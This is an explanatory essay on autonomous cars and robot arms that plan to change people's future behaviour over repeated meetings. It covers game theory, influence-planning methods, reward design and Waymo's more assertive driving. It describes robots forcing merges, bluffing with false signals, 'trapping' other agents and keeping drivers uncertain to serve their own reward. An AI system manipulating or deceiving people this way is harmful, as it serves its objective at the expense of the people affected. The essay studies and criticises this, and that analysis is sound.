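# Human-robot interaction as a repeated game: when may a robot shape a person's future behaviour?

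## Background: a person and a robot that keep meeting

An autonomous car and a commuter take the same slip road every weekday morning. The car has to get into the commuter's lane, and on most mornings it edges over the line, the commuter brakes, and the car merges in front of them. After a few weeks, the commuter drives differently. They may ease off as soon as they recognise the car, or close the gap early to keep it out. Either way, the car's past behaviour has changed how the commuter drives, and engineers can build a car that plans for this change.

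Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies robots that work with and around people. Its research on influence borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The ethical question of when a robot may shape a person's future behaviour is hard to state precisely without some of this mathematics.

### The merging game

Engineers build a robot to maximise a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, and they usually assume that people maximise one too. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example in which the car's score combines how far it travels with how far it stays from the human driver. Weights set how much speed matters relative to safety.

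Suppose that one morning's merge comes down to four outcomes, with the car's score first and the commuter's second. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Commuter yields | Commuter keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The −5 stands for a blocked merge, with hard braking or a scrape. If both hesitate, neither gains anything. Game theorists call a single round of a situation like this a stage game.

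A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the car is merging, the commuter's best response is to yield, which gives 1 rather than −5. If the car is waiting, the best response is to keep going, which gives 3 rather than 0. The same reasoning applies to the car, so two outcomes are stable: the car merges and the commuter yields, or the car waits and the commuter goes. Each is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side would gain by changing only its own move. The car prefers the first outcome and the commuter prefers the second.

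In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower then plays a best response. The leader's advantage comes entirely from committing first. A car that leads can calculate that merging will bring it 3 and waiting will bring it 1, so it merges. If the commuter had led, by visibly refusing to slow down, the car's best response would have been to wait.

Real planners do this with whole trajectories. For each sequence of steering and acceleration it considers, the car predicts the response that would score highest for the driver, then picks the sequence that scores best for itself given that response. It carries out the first step, observes what happens and plans again. This method assumes that the person takes the robot's behaviour as fixed and does not try to influence it in turn, as Dragan (2017) explains in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*.

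Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that people and robots act simultaneously on a real road, and that turn-taking is a modelling device. Because each driver's action depends on the other's, *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) lets the car move first to avoid an endless regress of mutual prediction. Dragan gives further reasons for not solving the full game: the computation is intractable, there are many equilibria, and people do not make everyday decisions that way. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still presents this approximation, in which a car plans against the driver's best response, and *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) adds a mechanism for adapting the roles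 of leader and follower.

### The same game every morning

A repeated game is a single game, called the stage game, played many times by the same players. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* notes that the rules stay the same with each repetition while the history grows. This matters because either player can base its current move on that history.

Game theorists use a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, to compare a loss today with gains later. A point tomorrow is worth δ points today, a point the day after is worth δ², and so on. One can also read δ as the probability of another meeting, which suits a commuter who doesn't know when the car will change its route.

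Suppose the car has been merging and the commuter yielding, which gives the commuter 1 point each morning. If the commuter refuses one day, they get −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6. If the car then waits on every later morning, the commuter gets 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2 each time. Those gains add up to 2δ/(1 − δ) on average, which exceeds 6 when δ is greater than 0.75. At exactly 0.75, there are three more meetings on average, and three gains of 2 equal the loss. A daily commuter with a δ of 0.95 would lose 6 points by refusing and gain an average of 38 over the later mornings.

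Whether the commuter gains by refusing to yield depends on how quickly the car gives way. If the car starts to wait only after k refusals in a row, refusing is worthwhile only when δ^k exceeds 0.75. This requires δ above about 0.87 for two refusals and above about 0.97 for ten. If the car never gives way, the commuter does best to yield every morning, however patient they are. Whoever programs the car's reaction to refusals therefore also determines how patient a commuter must be to gain by refusing.

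The payoffs are symmetric, so the same calculation applies to the car. Suppose the commuter habitually keeps going and the car habitually waits, earning 1 point a morning. Compared with waiting, merging anyway loses the car 6 points that morning, but gains it 2 points every morning afterwards if the commuter yields from then on. A car that maximises only today's score, and expects the commuter to block it, will wait. A car that maximises its long-run score with a δ above 0.75 will merge, provided it predicts that the commuter will start yielding as a result.

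The folk theorem, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone had published it, shows that almost any pattern of average payoffs can persist as an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The pattern has to be achievable in the game and give each player more than the minimum the other could hold them to. In the merging game that minimum is 1 point for each player, as long as neither randomises. Taking turns meets both conditions, with an average of 2 points each. So does an arrangement in which the car merges nine mornings out of ten, which averages 2.8 points for the car and 1.2 for the commuter, and so does the reverse. The threat of punishment sustains each arrangement, because anyone who departs from it loses more later than they gain at once.

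The theorem does not predict which arrangement a given pair will reach. Some arrangements are much worse for the commuter than others, and a robot that can steer the commuter's expectations has some influence over which one the pair reaches.

### Cars that plan for their effect on drivers

The idea entered robotics largely through Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Until then, autonomous cars had predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. According to Dragan, a co-author of the paper, a car that treats people as obstacles may never merge onto a highway and may get stuck at a four-way stop. Sadigh and colleagues observed that other drivers react to what the car does, whether or not the car accounts for it, so they gave the car a model of those reactions.

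The researchers used the Stackelberg model and treated the driver as an optimal planner. They estimated the driver's reward function with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The car then used that function to plan. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation produced these signals without anyone programming them.

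Dragan reports that, in a driving simulator, people reacted to this car in ways that earned it significantly more reward than a car that treated people as obstacles. This is good evidence that the method works, but the study measured success by the robot's own reward. In the later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues let the car learn about the particular driver as it drove. It could inch forward at an intersection and use the driver's reaction to estimate their driving style or how attentive they were.

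### What counts as influence

Sagheb and colleagues turned the idea into a formal definition in their 2025 framework. It applies where the robot's score depends on what the person does and the person's score depends on what the robot does. Each side has a policy, a rule that turns everything it has observed so far into its next action. The robot begins with an initial policy and the person with a baseline one. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

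- its expected cumulative reward is higher than that of the robot's initial policy;
- the person, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their baseline.

In their example, a car's task is to keep a human driver at a safe speed. At first the car plans to stay in the right lane while the driver speeds along the left. If it merges into the driver's lane instead, the driver switches from aggressive to defensive driving and the car's reward rises, so the new policy is influential.

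Neither condition depends on the person's welfare, knowledge or consent. When the car in the merging game switches from waiting to merging, its score rises from 1 to 3 and the commuter's falls from 3 to 1, which counts as influence. A car that reverses a little to let someone through can also count, as can one that gets its way with a false indicator signal. But a car that switches from merging to waiting does not count, because its own reward falls, even though it changes the commuter's behaviour much to the commuter's benefit.

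This definition is sensible for engineering purposes. People change their behaviour around robots for many reasons, and Sagheb and colleagues want to pick out the changes that serve the robot's task. They also hope for influence that is good for people, as does Sadigh in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, which summarises work on cars that "positively influence" other vehicles. But that benefit has to come from the choice of reward function. The car in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) has access to the driver's cost function and can compute how much each manoeuvre would inconvenience the driver, but the researchers still had to include that inconvenience in the car's own cost function to make it courteous. If the car in the merging game counted the commuter's points equally with its own, merging and waiting would both come to 4, and it would have no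 reason to prefer merging.

Philosophers sort influence by how it works on the person. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) between them supply the usual distinctions:

- Persuasion offers a person reasons that they can think about and evaluate.
- A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive change to the setting of a choice, meant to get people to choose better.
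- Coercion constrains a person's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends.
- Deception plants a false belief.
- Manipulation is wrongful or suspect influence that is neither honest persuasion nor force, and theories differ on whether hiddenness, trickery or pressure makes it so.

The categories overlap, since Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Robotics researchers use these words more loosely. For example, Sagheb and colleagues write of "manipulating the human's behavior" when they only mean changing it.

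An ordinary merge is hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out Robert Nozick's account, in which a coercer credibly conveys that an action will have a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining, and the other person refrains partly for that reason. A car with its nose over the line comes close. Its move is meant to stop the commuter from going, going would now leave them 6 points worse off than yielding, and they yield because they believe the car will hold its course. But a moving car may not "convey a claim" in Nozick's sense, and people don't usually call it coercion when human drivers do the same to each other. If the car would have backed off, the merge was a bluff, and "deception" may be the better word.

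Roboticists often begin from the point that influence is inevitable whenever people and robots share a space, but this does not make every kind of influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train, on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses the crush to shove a rival candidate out of the door. The shove is wrong even though some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, a car cannot help affecting the commuter, but that does not mean it may choose whichever effect best serves its objective.

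### What changes when the meetings repeat

In a single meeting, the commuter can see most of what matters: the car is trying to merge into the gap, and not braking would risk a collision. Over many meetings, the reason for a move may lie outside the meeting in which it happens. If a car forces its way in one morning so that the commuter will yield for months afterwards, the commuter could judge that merge accurately and still miss its purpose, because that morning the car would look merely rude or faulty.

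A one-off merge changes one of the commuter's actions, but a planned series of merges can change a habit or expectation that the commuter brings to encounters with everyone else. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make them more aggressive drivers. Some of the resulting harm would fall on other road users, who are not part of a game between one car and one commuter.

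Repetition also gives the robot time to study its partner. Susser and colleagues worry about digital platforms that keep learning about people as people use them. A car that can probe a driver at one intersection could likewise learn a good deal over two hundred mornings, especially if it has a model of how that driver adapts. Repetition can help the commuter too, because a refusal that makes no sense in a single meeting can be worthwhile over many, but only if the commuter realises that the mornings are connected and the car is one that gives way.

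## How a robot can plan to change a person's future behaviour

To plan for its effect on someone, a robot needs a model that predicts that person's behaviour from the robot's own. The earliest model predicts only the person's next actions. Later ones also predict how the person's strategy will shift by the next meeting, and the most recent predict slower changes in how the person chooses a strategy.

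### Predicting a best response

Let a be the car's planned sequence of steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, h the commuter's sequence, and s the positions and speeds of both cars at the start. R_R(s, a, h) is the car's total reward over that stretch, and R_H(s, a, h) is the commuter's. The method of Sadigh and colleagues solves one maximisation problem inside another:

h*(a) = the h that maximises R_H(s, a, h)

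a* = the a that maximises R_R(s, a, h*(a))

The first line is the commuter's best response, and the second is the car's choice as leader. Roboticists call this nested optimisation.

To do this, the car needs an estimate of R_H. Sadigh writes it as a weighted sum of features that engineers pick by hand, such as the distance to the lane boundaries or to other cars, with weights learned from people driving in a simulator. Individual drivers differ from the average, and Dragan explains how a robot can adjust for this while interacting with them. The method assumes that people are approximately rational, so that the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to exp(R_H). High-scoring sequences are the most likely, but no sequence is impossible. After each of the commuter's actions, the car assigns more probability to the reward functions under which that action would have scored well.

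The car has to solve the inner problem again for every plan it considers in the outer one, which takes a lot of computation. The cars in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* therefore each consider their effect on only one human driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed.

A more serious limitation for repeated meetings is that h* depends only on s and a, and not on what the car did on earlier days. The car can learn that this commuter is more cautious than most, but it treats the caution as a permanent trait, so it predicts the same response to the hundredth merge as to the first.

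### Learning a strategy that shifts between meetings

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an autonomous car and a driver who have similar commutes and meet every day. The car is meant to slow the driver down near heavy traffic or roadworks. At the first meeting, the driver slows when the car slows. But if the car braked for no apparent reason, the driver may go round it the next time, and a car that plans for the old response will fail to slow the driver.

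Their solution is to summarise the driver's current way of acting in a hidden variable z, the latent strategy. It stays constant during a meeting and can change before the next one:

zᵢ₊₁ ∼ f(zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the record of what happened in meeting i, and ∼ means that the new strategy is drawn from a probability distribution. Since τᵢ includes the car's actions, what the car does today can affect tomorrow's strategy.

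The car uses two neural networks to learn the strategies, without being told what they are. An encoder compresses the record of one meeting into eight numbers, which serve as a prediction of z for the next meeting. A decoder uses those numbers to predict how the next meeting will unfold and what rewards the car will get. When the decoder's predictions are wrong, training adjusts both networks. Good predictions require information about what the other driver is going to do, so the eight numbers come to represent a strategy. Unlike nested optimisation, this method doesn't need the driver's reward function.

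The car also learns, by trial and error, which actions to take for each predicted z. Training maximises the sum over all meetings of γⁱ × (expected reward in meeting i), where γ is a discount factor like the commuter's δ. This sum includes no bonus for influencing anyone. The car learns to influence drivers because some of their strategies earn it more reward than others, and training favours behaviour that leads to those strategies. In Xie and colleagues' example, a driver can either avoid the car or trust and follow it. Following is better for the car, so it first establishes trust with a speeding driver and only later slows them down.

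Xie and colleagues' clearest demonstration is a simulation in which an agent has to reach a hidden target on a circle. If the agent ends a meeting inside the circle, the target moves 0.2 radians clockwise before the next one; if it ends outside, the target moves the same distance anticlockwise. An agent trained to do well only in the current meeting followed the target accurately. An agent trained to maximise total reward over many meetings deliberately overshot and undershot, which kept the target swinging back and forth near the agent's starting point. It lost some accuracy in each meeting but earned more reward overall. Xie and colleagues call this trapping the other agent.

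In another experiment, two robot arms played air hockey, and the striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a block. A blocker moving at random stopped 18% of shots. By the end of training, a blocker using a standard learning method without z stopped 44%, and one using the full method stopped 91%. When the blocker was given a bonus for blocks on the left, it learned to draw 41% of the shots there. That is close to the limit of one half for a striker that changes target every time.

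There is much less evidence from people. A version of the robot that predicted strategies without trying to influence them blocked 29 of one expert player's 40 shots, while the standard method blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had also intended to test the influencing version on people, but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a human shot was slightly off. Their results show that a robot can learn to steer an opponent who follows a simple rule, but not whether it could steer a person.

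### A fast strategy and a slow response rule

The function f never changes. If being cut up yesterday makes the commuter cautious today, the model predicts that it will still do so in a year. The 2025 framework of Sagheb and colleagues drops this assumption by adding a second hidden variable, φ, for the rule that governs how the person picks a strategy:

h = π(s, z)

next z = g_short(s, a, h, z, φ)

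next φ = g_long(s, a, h, φ)

In this model a and h are single actions. The first line is the person's policy, under which the commuter's action depends on the traffic and on their current strategy. The second line updates the strategy according to the response rule, and the third updates the rule itself. φ could be a short list of rules, such as "slow down if the car merges, accelerate otherwise", or the weights of a neural network.

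The robot then plans over the combined state x = (s, z, φ). It chooses only its own actions and affects everything else through them. Engineers call such a system underactuated. A crane is an example, since the operator drives the trolley and can steer the swinging load only by moving the trolley.

To see how one action travels through the model, suppose the commuter's rule at first is "if the car cuts in, be careful around it". Once the car has merged in more than three of the last six meetings, the rule becomes "if the car cuts in, shut it out". Sagheb and colleagues used the same threshold for a simulated driver. With the scores from the merging game, a car that merges every morning has the following week:

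| Morning | Commuter's strategy (z) | Response rule (φ) | What happens | Car's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ordinary | Be careful | Commuter brakes late, car merges | 3 |
| Tuesday | Defensive | Be careful | Commuter eases off early, car merges | 3 |
| Wednesday | Defensive | Be careful | Commuter eases off early, car merges | 3 |
| Thursday | Defensive | Be careful, until the fourth merge | Commuter eases off early, car merges | 3 |
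| Friday | Assertive | Shut it out | Commuter closes the gap, merge fails | −5 |

Monday's merge makes the commuter brake at once. By Tuesday it has changed z, and the commuter now eases off as soon as they see the car. The merge also adds one to a tally, which has no visible effect for days. The fourth merge, on Thursday, changes φ. From then on, a recent merge makes the commuter close the gap, whereas earlier in the week it made them careful. If the car had waited on Monday, the tally would have been three on Thursday evening and Friday's merge would have succeeded. Merging on Monday instead of waiting gained the car 2 points but lost it 8 on Friday.

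Suppose also that a failed merge frightens the commuter back to the first rule and resets the tally. A car that always merges will repeat this week indefinitely and average 1.4 points a morning. A car that plans for the change in φ can merge on three of every six mornings and wait on the others. The rule never changes, and the car averages 2 points a morning, the best long-run average it can get from this commuter. The commuter also averages 2, compared with −0.2 when the car always merges.

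In this case, planning further ahead makes the car less aggressive, but this is because of the commuter's rule, not because the planner limits aggressive driving. If the commuter instead blocked four merges and then always gave way, a car that planned far enough ahead would keep pushing in through all four failures so that it could merge freely afterwards.

### Acting on what the car cannot see

The car can measure s but has to infer z and φ, so Sagheb and colleagues treat the problem as a mixed-observability Markov decision process. A Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of choices, consists of a set of possible states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still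 matters. In a partially observable process, the agent has only imperfect evidence about the state. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) defines mixed observability as the case where part of the state is fully visible and the rest is hidden.

*Time-Optimal Navigation in Uncertain Environments with High-Level Specifications* (2021) points out that, with this division, the robot has to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possibility, only about the hidden part. This saves a lot of computation. If there were two strategies, two response rules and 1,000 distinguishable arrangements of the two cars, the robot would need to track 4 probabilities instead of 4,000.

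The car updates its belief each time the commuter acts. It multiplies the probability of each combination of z and φ by the chance of seeing that action under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before the next observation, it updates the belief again using g_short and g_long, because the strategy and the rule may have changed.

Some invented numbers show why the car learns about φ more slowly than about z. Suppose the car is 90% confident that the commuter follows the careful rule. A commuter with that rule drives defensively on 90% of mornings, and one with the "shut it out" rule does so on 20%. Defensive drivers accelerate at a merging car 10% of the time, and assertive drivers do so 70% of the time. Suppose the car then noses over the line and the commuter accelerates.

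The probability that the commuter is driving defensively this morning falls from 83% to 41%. The probability that they still follow the careful rule falls only from 90% to 71%, because even careful people are impatient on some mornings. If the same thing happens on the next two mornings, the probability that they follow the careful rule drops to 41% and then to 16%, provided the car assumes for simplicity that φ doesn't change in between.

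Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, carry out this kind of inference in a working vehicle. Their φ is the driver's belief about the car, on a scale from assertive to defensive. They track φ with a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses. Each of the 20 guesses about φ has its own 50 guesses about z, and a guess about z gains weight when it fits the driver's recent actions. Those actions are weak evidence about φ, because φ affects them only through z. The filter therefore also uses the gap between the cars and how fast it is closing, assuming that a forceful merge convinces a driver that the car won't yield.

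Choosing actions is harder than updating the belief. An ideal planner would consider everything the commuter might do, what the car would learn from each response, and how it could use that knowledge later. Such a planner might have the car edge towards the lane to see how the commuter reacts. Sagheb and colleagues used a solver that approximates this ideal planner by sampling possible futures.

Mun and colleagues consider such solvers too slow for larger problems. Their car takes its average estimate of z and φ, projects it forward without randomness, and compares 100 candidate plans, which takes about 0.11 seconds per step. In their simulations, each plan covers only five seconds, so the car never works out what will happen tomorrow morning. Instead, the researchers decided in advance which beliefs about the car are useful to it, and they score each plan's effect on the driver's belief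 accordingly. This score can favour keeping the driver uncertain.

### The earlier methods as special cases

Sagheb and colleagues show that removing some parts of their framework yields both older approaches. To recover nested optimisation, they leave out φ and set z equal to the car's entire planned sequence of actions, as if the driver could see it in advance. Nothing is then hidden, and the best plan is the a* of the two-line formula.

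The learned-strategy methods can be recovered by keeping z, holding the response rule constant (next φ = φ), and replacing the belief with a single best guess. The robot also plans as though it will learn all the hidden variables at the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to probe. Both simplifications omit g_long, the slow change in how the person responds.

The line between fast and slow change, however, depends partly on how the engineer defines the variables. Xie and colleagues report that their method also coped with simulated opponents whose strategy depended on several past meetings. An engineer could fold φ into a larger z that includes the tally of recent merges. g_long is also a fixed rule, one level up, so it would not cover a commuter who got bored with the whole routine, or who read about the car in a newspaper and decided to test it. The framework lets engineers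 represent long-term adaptation, but they still have to find out how people adapt.

### A hundred meetings with simulated drivers

Sagheb and colleagues first tested the framework on simulated people. In a highway simulation, the autonomous car started ahead of a human driver and tried to slow the driver down without crashing. Each driver met the car 100 times. Drivers started as followers in a Stackelberg game, but became leaders if the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the past six meetings. After a crash, they went back to following.

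A car using nested optimisation kept predicting that the driver would act as a follower, even after the driver had become a leader. A car using the full framework could anticipate the switch. By the end of the 100 meetings, the full-framework car held drivers to significantly less progress along the road than the nested-optimisation car did, and it had fewer collisions and a higher average reward.

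A second set of simulations compared the framework with a learned-strategy method on three tasks, with 50 simulated people per task and 100 meetings each. The researchers gave both methods the person's position, which often revealed z, so the comparison depended mainly on φ. The full framework influenced people more often in all three tasks. It trapped an evader at the top of a circle and got drivers to move out of the car's way. In the third task, a robot arm earned its reward by reaching for the same object as its human partner, and the researchers counted a success whenever the person went for the object closest to the robot. A high score means that the arm changed which object the person picked, whether or not the person needed that object.

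These simulations show that if people respond to repeated merging in roughly this way, a car that ignores their response will lose its influence and crash more, while a car that models it can keep people driving slowly for a long time. Simulation is a good way to test this because the researchers know the true response rule and can run thousands of encounters without putting anyone at risk.

The simulation does not show whether people respond this way, because Sagheb and colleagues wrote the three-in-six rule themselves. The φ in their planner also had the same two settings as the simulated driver, leading or following. The planner had to work out which setting applied, but it was never tested with a driver who fitted neither. Real drivers in the group's laboratory studies yielded less as the meetings went on, which supports the general idea that people adapt but not this particular rule.

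Even the direction of the slow change is uncertain. In the highway simulation, a car that keeps merging makes drivers more assertive. In the model in Mun and colleagues' planner, drivers yield to a car that seems assertive and push ahead of one that seems defensive. Their simulated driver follows the same rule, except that it turns aggressive whenever it has been fairly sure about the car for several steps. Each assumption is plausible for some drivers, but a planner that relied on the wrong one could produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

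Mun and colleagues compared their simulated drivers with 30 real people in a driving simulator. The filter predicted the positions of both about equally well, with an average error of roughly 0.05 one step ahead and between 0.5 and 0.6 over five steps, which is useful evidence that the model describes short stretches of driving. The evidence for φ is weaker because nobody can observe a driver's belief directly. They reconstructed it from the recordings by assuming that a driver's strategy depends on belief, and that belief depends on how close recent merges were. The filter uses the same assumptions, so it would agree with the reconstruction to some extent even if those assumptions were wrong.

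A simulation can also match people on most measures and be far off on one. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI assistants on simulated users, compares these users with 45 real participants in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most of the differences between kinds of people, particularly in trust and in how they felt about interruptions, but they spoke to the assistant far more often than the real participants did.

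These driving simulations cannot show whether influencing people makes them drive more aggressively on other journeys, or what they think of being influenced, because the simulated driver makes no other journeys and has no opinions.

### What the driving reward asks for

In the highway simulation and in the group's driving studies with real people, the car's reward at each time step was:

r_R = −(speed of the person's car) − 10 × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0)

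Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the driver at a safe speed, and in their earlier paper as keeping other drivers below the speed limit, but the formula contains no speed limit. If the limit is 30 metres per second and the driver is doing 28, the car scores higher by slowing them to 20, and higher still by stopping them. Speed counts as negative in reverse, so the car would score highest by making the driver reverse. The car's only other task is to avoid crashes, and it gets no credit for its own progress.

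The planner modelled the driver's reward as their speed, minus 100 for a collision, along with a term for staying on the road. The car's reward has the opposite speed term, so the car loses as much as the driver gains from going faster. The car's collision penalty is only 10. A driver with that much more to lose from a crash will usually give way, and the planner can exploit this. The penalty is also small compared with what the car can gain over a long meeting. Slowing the driver by a tenth of a unit over all 120 steps of a simulated meeting adds 12 points to the car's reward, more than it loses in a one-step collision.

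A reward closer to the stated aim would penalise only the excess over the limit:

r_R = −max(0, speed − limit) − 10 × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0)

With this version, the car would gain nothing by slowing a driver who was already within the speed limit. Designers would still need to consider how much weight to give a collision relative to other outcomes.

The simpler reward formula is adequate for testing whether a car can keep affecting drivers over many meetings, which is what the researchers wanted to know. It also uses a driver's progress along the road, which is easy to measure. But in these studies, successful influence means that the driver got less far, whether or not they had been speeding.

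The same feature goes back to the first of these cars. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, note that Sadigh and colleagues had put the negative square of the human's speed into the car's reward, which makes a standstill the best outcome. They accept that this works when engineers want to specify the human's behaviour directly, but warn that a car pursuing its own goals by the same method may act selfishly. Their alternative has the car plan for a joint reward:

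R_J = αR_R + (1 − α)R_H

The selfishness factor α runs from 0, where only the human's reward counts, to 1, where only the car's does. Bansal and colleagues tested six values of α with licensed drivers in a simulated double merge, in which two side-by-side cars had to swap lanes before the road ended. People completed the merge significantly faster when α was 0.6 than when it was 1, and a balanced setting shortened the merge for the autonomous car too.

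Both cars could gain in that task because each car's goal was the lane the other was leaving. The reward in the later driving studies does not let both gain. If α is 0.5, the car's −speed and the driver's +speed terms cancel, and the reward no longer favours slowing the driver down.

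## The view that robots should plan their influence

Roboticists who argue for planned influence start from the fact that a robot near people affects them whatever it does. Sagheb and colleagues call this influence inevitable. In their example, if a car merges aggressively, drivers may become defensive to give it space, and if it always yields, they may become aggressive around it. If the car's model leaves this effect out, the car still influences the commuters it meets every day, but in ways nobody has chosen.

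Simulator studies support this starting point. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether the other car yielded, didn't yield or responded to them. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed a difference in how other cars behaved reported changing their own driving. Some kept a larger distance or waited for the other car to act first. So even a car that yields influences how people drive, at least over a short drive.

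Planning can also make a car drive more gently, as when the car held back so that the commuter would not start blocking it.

### Smoother traffic and faster reaching

The best evidence that planned influence can help people comes from a circular test track. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which drivers were told only to keep a safe distance. After about 90 seconds, a stable wave had formed, with every car repeatedly speeding up and braking. One of the cars could control its own speed. When researchers switched this control on, the wave soon died out, although humans were driving the other 20 cars. When a person took over the speed again, the wave came back.

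*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) suggests that the adaptive cruise control already in some new cars could in principle noticeably reduce stop-and-go waves. The experiment used real drivers on a ring track, and none of them had to give anything up. But the wave returned, which suggests that the car had not changed anyone's habits, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting influence.

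*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* describes a more intrusive plan. Autonomous cars can follow one another closely, so a road holds more vehicles if the autonomous ones travel together. The autonomous cars first move into their assigned lanes. If a human driver is still in one of those lanes, the autonomous car in front slows down until the driver loses patience and moves over.

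With realistic following distances, the best arrangement of vehicles would raise capacity by at most about 20% over spreading autonomous cars evenly across the lanes. In a standard traffic model, the delay from congestion falls with the fourth power of capacity, so a 20% increase would cut it roughly in half. The drivers who had to move over would share in that benefit. The researchers tested the plan only in simulation, on 20 vehicles, and each simulated driver's response was fixed. Real commuters might learn to stay in their lane if the same cars pushed them out of it every day.

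Influence can also cause a collision if the person doesn't react as the robot expects. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, address this with a robot arm and a simulated person who reach for objects on the same table. There are two mugs and two bottles. The person wants a different type of object from the robot's, so the robot can send them towards a mug by reaching for a bottle. It chooses its action a by solving

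min over a of [ max over h in H(a) of V(next state) ]

V is zero or less when the robot can still reach an object without a collision. H(a) is the set of actions h that a learned model predicts are plausible for the person, given the robot's plan. Pandya and colleagues include every reasonably likely response in H(a), so the robot relies on its influence only when it expects to be able to avoid a collision. Including everything a person could physically do would make the robot too cautious, and including only the likeliest response could make it collide with someone who did something else.

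Over 1,000 simulated trials, the influencing robot took 1.9 seconds on average to reach an object, compared with 2.6 seconds for a robot that prepared for the worst and 2.5 for one that predicted the person's movements but ignored its own effect on them. The influencing robot collided in 1.9% of trials, compared with 1.4% and 1.5% for the other two. Its collision rate was 1.8% with a person who never changed their mind and 3.8% with one who always went for whichever object seemed to be the robot's goal.

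These results show that a robot can exploit its influence with few extra collisions, at least in simulation. The gain was in speed, so there is no evidence here that influence made anyone safer. "Safe" also means only that the arms don't collide, so the robot could take the bottle the person had wanted and still count as safe.

### What a car that always yields teaches people

A commuter who knows that an autonomous car will always wait does best to keep going every morning. Adam Millard-Ball argued more generally in 2018 that if autonomous cars always yield, the best strategy for everyone around them is to go first.

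*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, works out the consequences for a city. Pedestrians who cross against the lights risk being hit, and a robotaxi that always brakes removes that risk. Once people realise this, more will step out. Cyclists may stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers may double-park in front of robotaxis because nothing happens when they do. Passengers, buses and ambulances would lose time.

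The essay's gridlocked city is a forecast, but people already take advantage of cautious cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a driver who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo robotaxi has the right of way, because she knows it will stop. The consequences can be much worse than a few seconds' delay. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes three passengers in San Francisco who were trapped for six minutes while a man punched the windows. The car would not move with a person so close, and drove off only once he was far enough away.

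In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for the same pattern in recordings made by Waymo's cars. They compared 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 of a driver cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. The difference was almost as large when they compared only cases at similar speeds.

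Drivers may be exploiting the Waymos, or, as Alhuraish and colleagues suggest, they may have noticed that Waymos brake reliably and correctly concluded that a shorter gap is safe. Waymos also leave more space ahead of them, which may give other cars room to squeeze in. The drivers who cut in were typically travelling about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, which makes a short gap less dangerous because they were pulling away. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of Waymos, at 9.1% of cases against 14.4%. The recordings are therefore weak evidence of bullying, though they do show that people drive differently around these cars.

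### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Waymo has already changed how its cars drive. In June 2025, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* reported that the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. In December, a Waymo director told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

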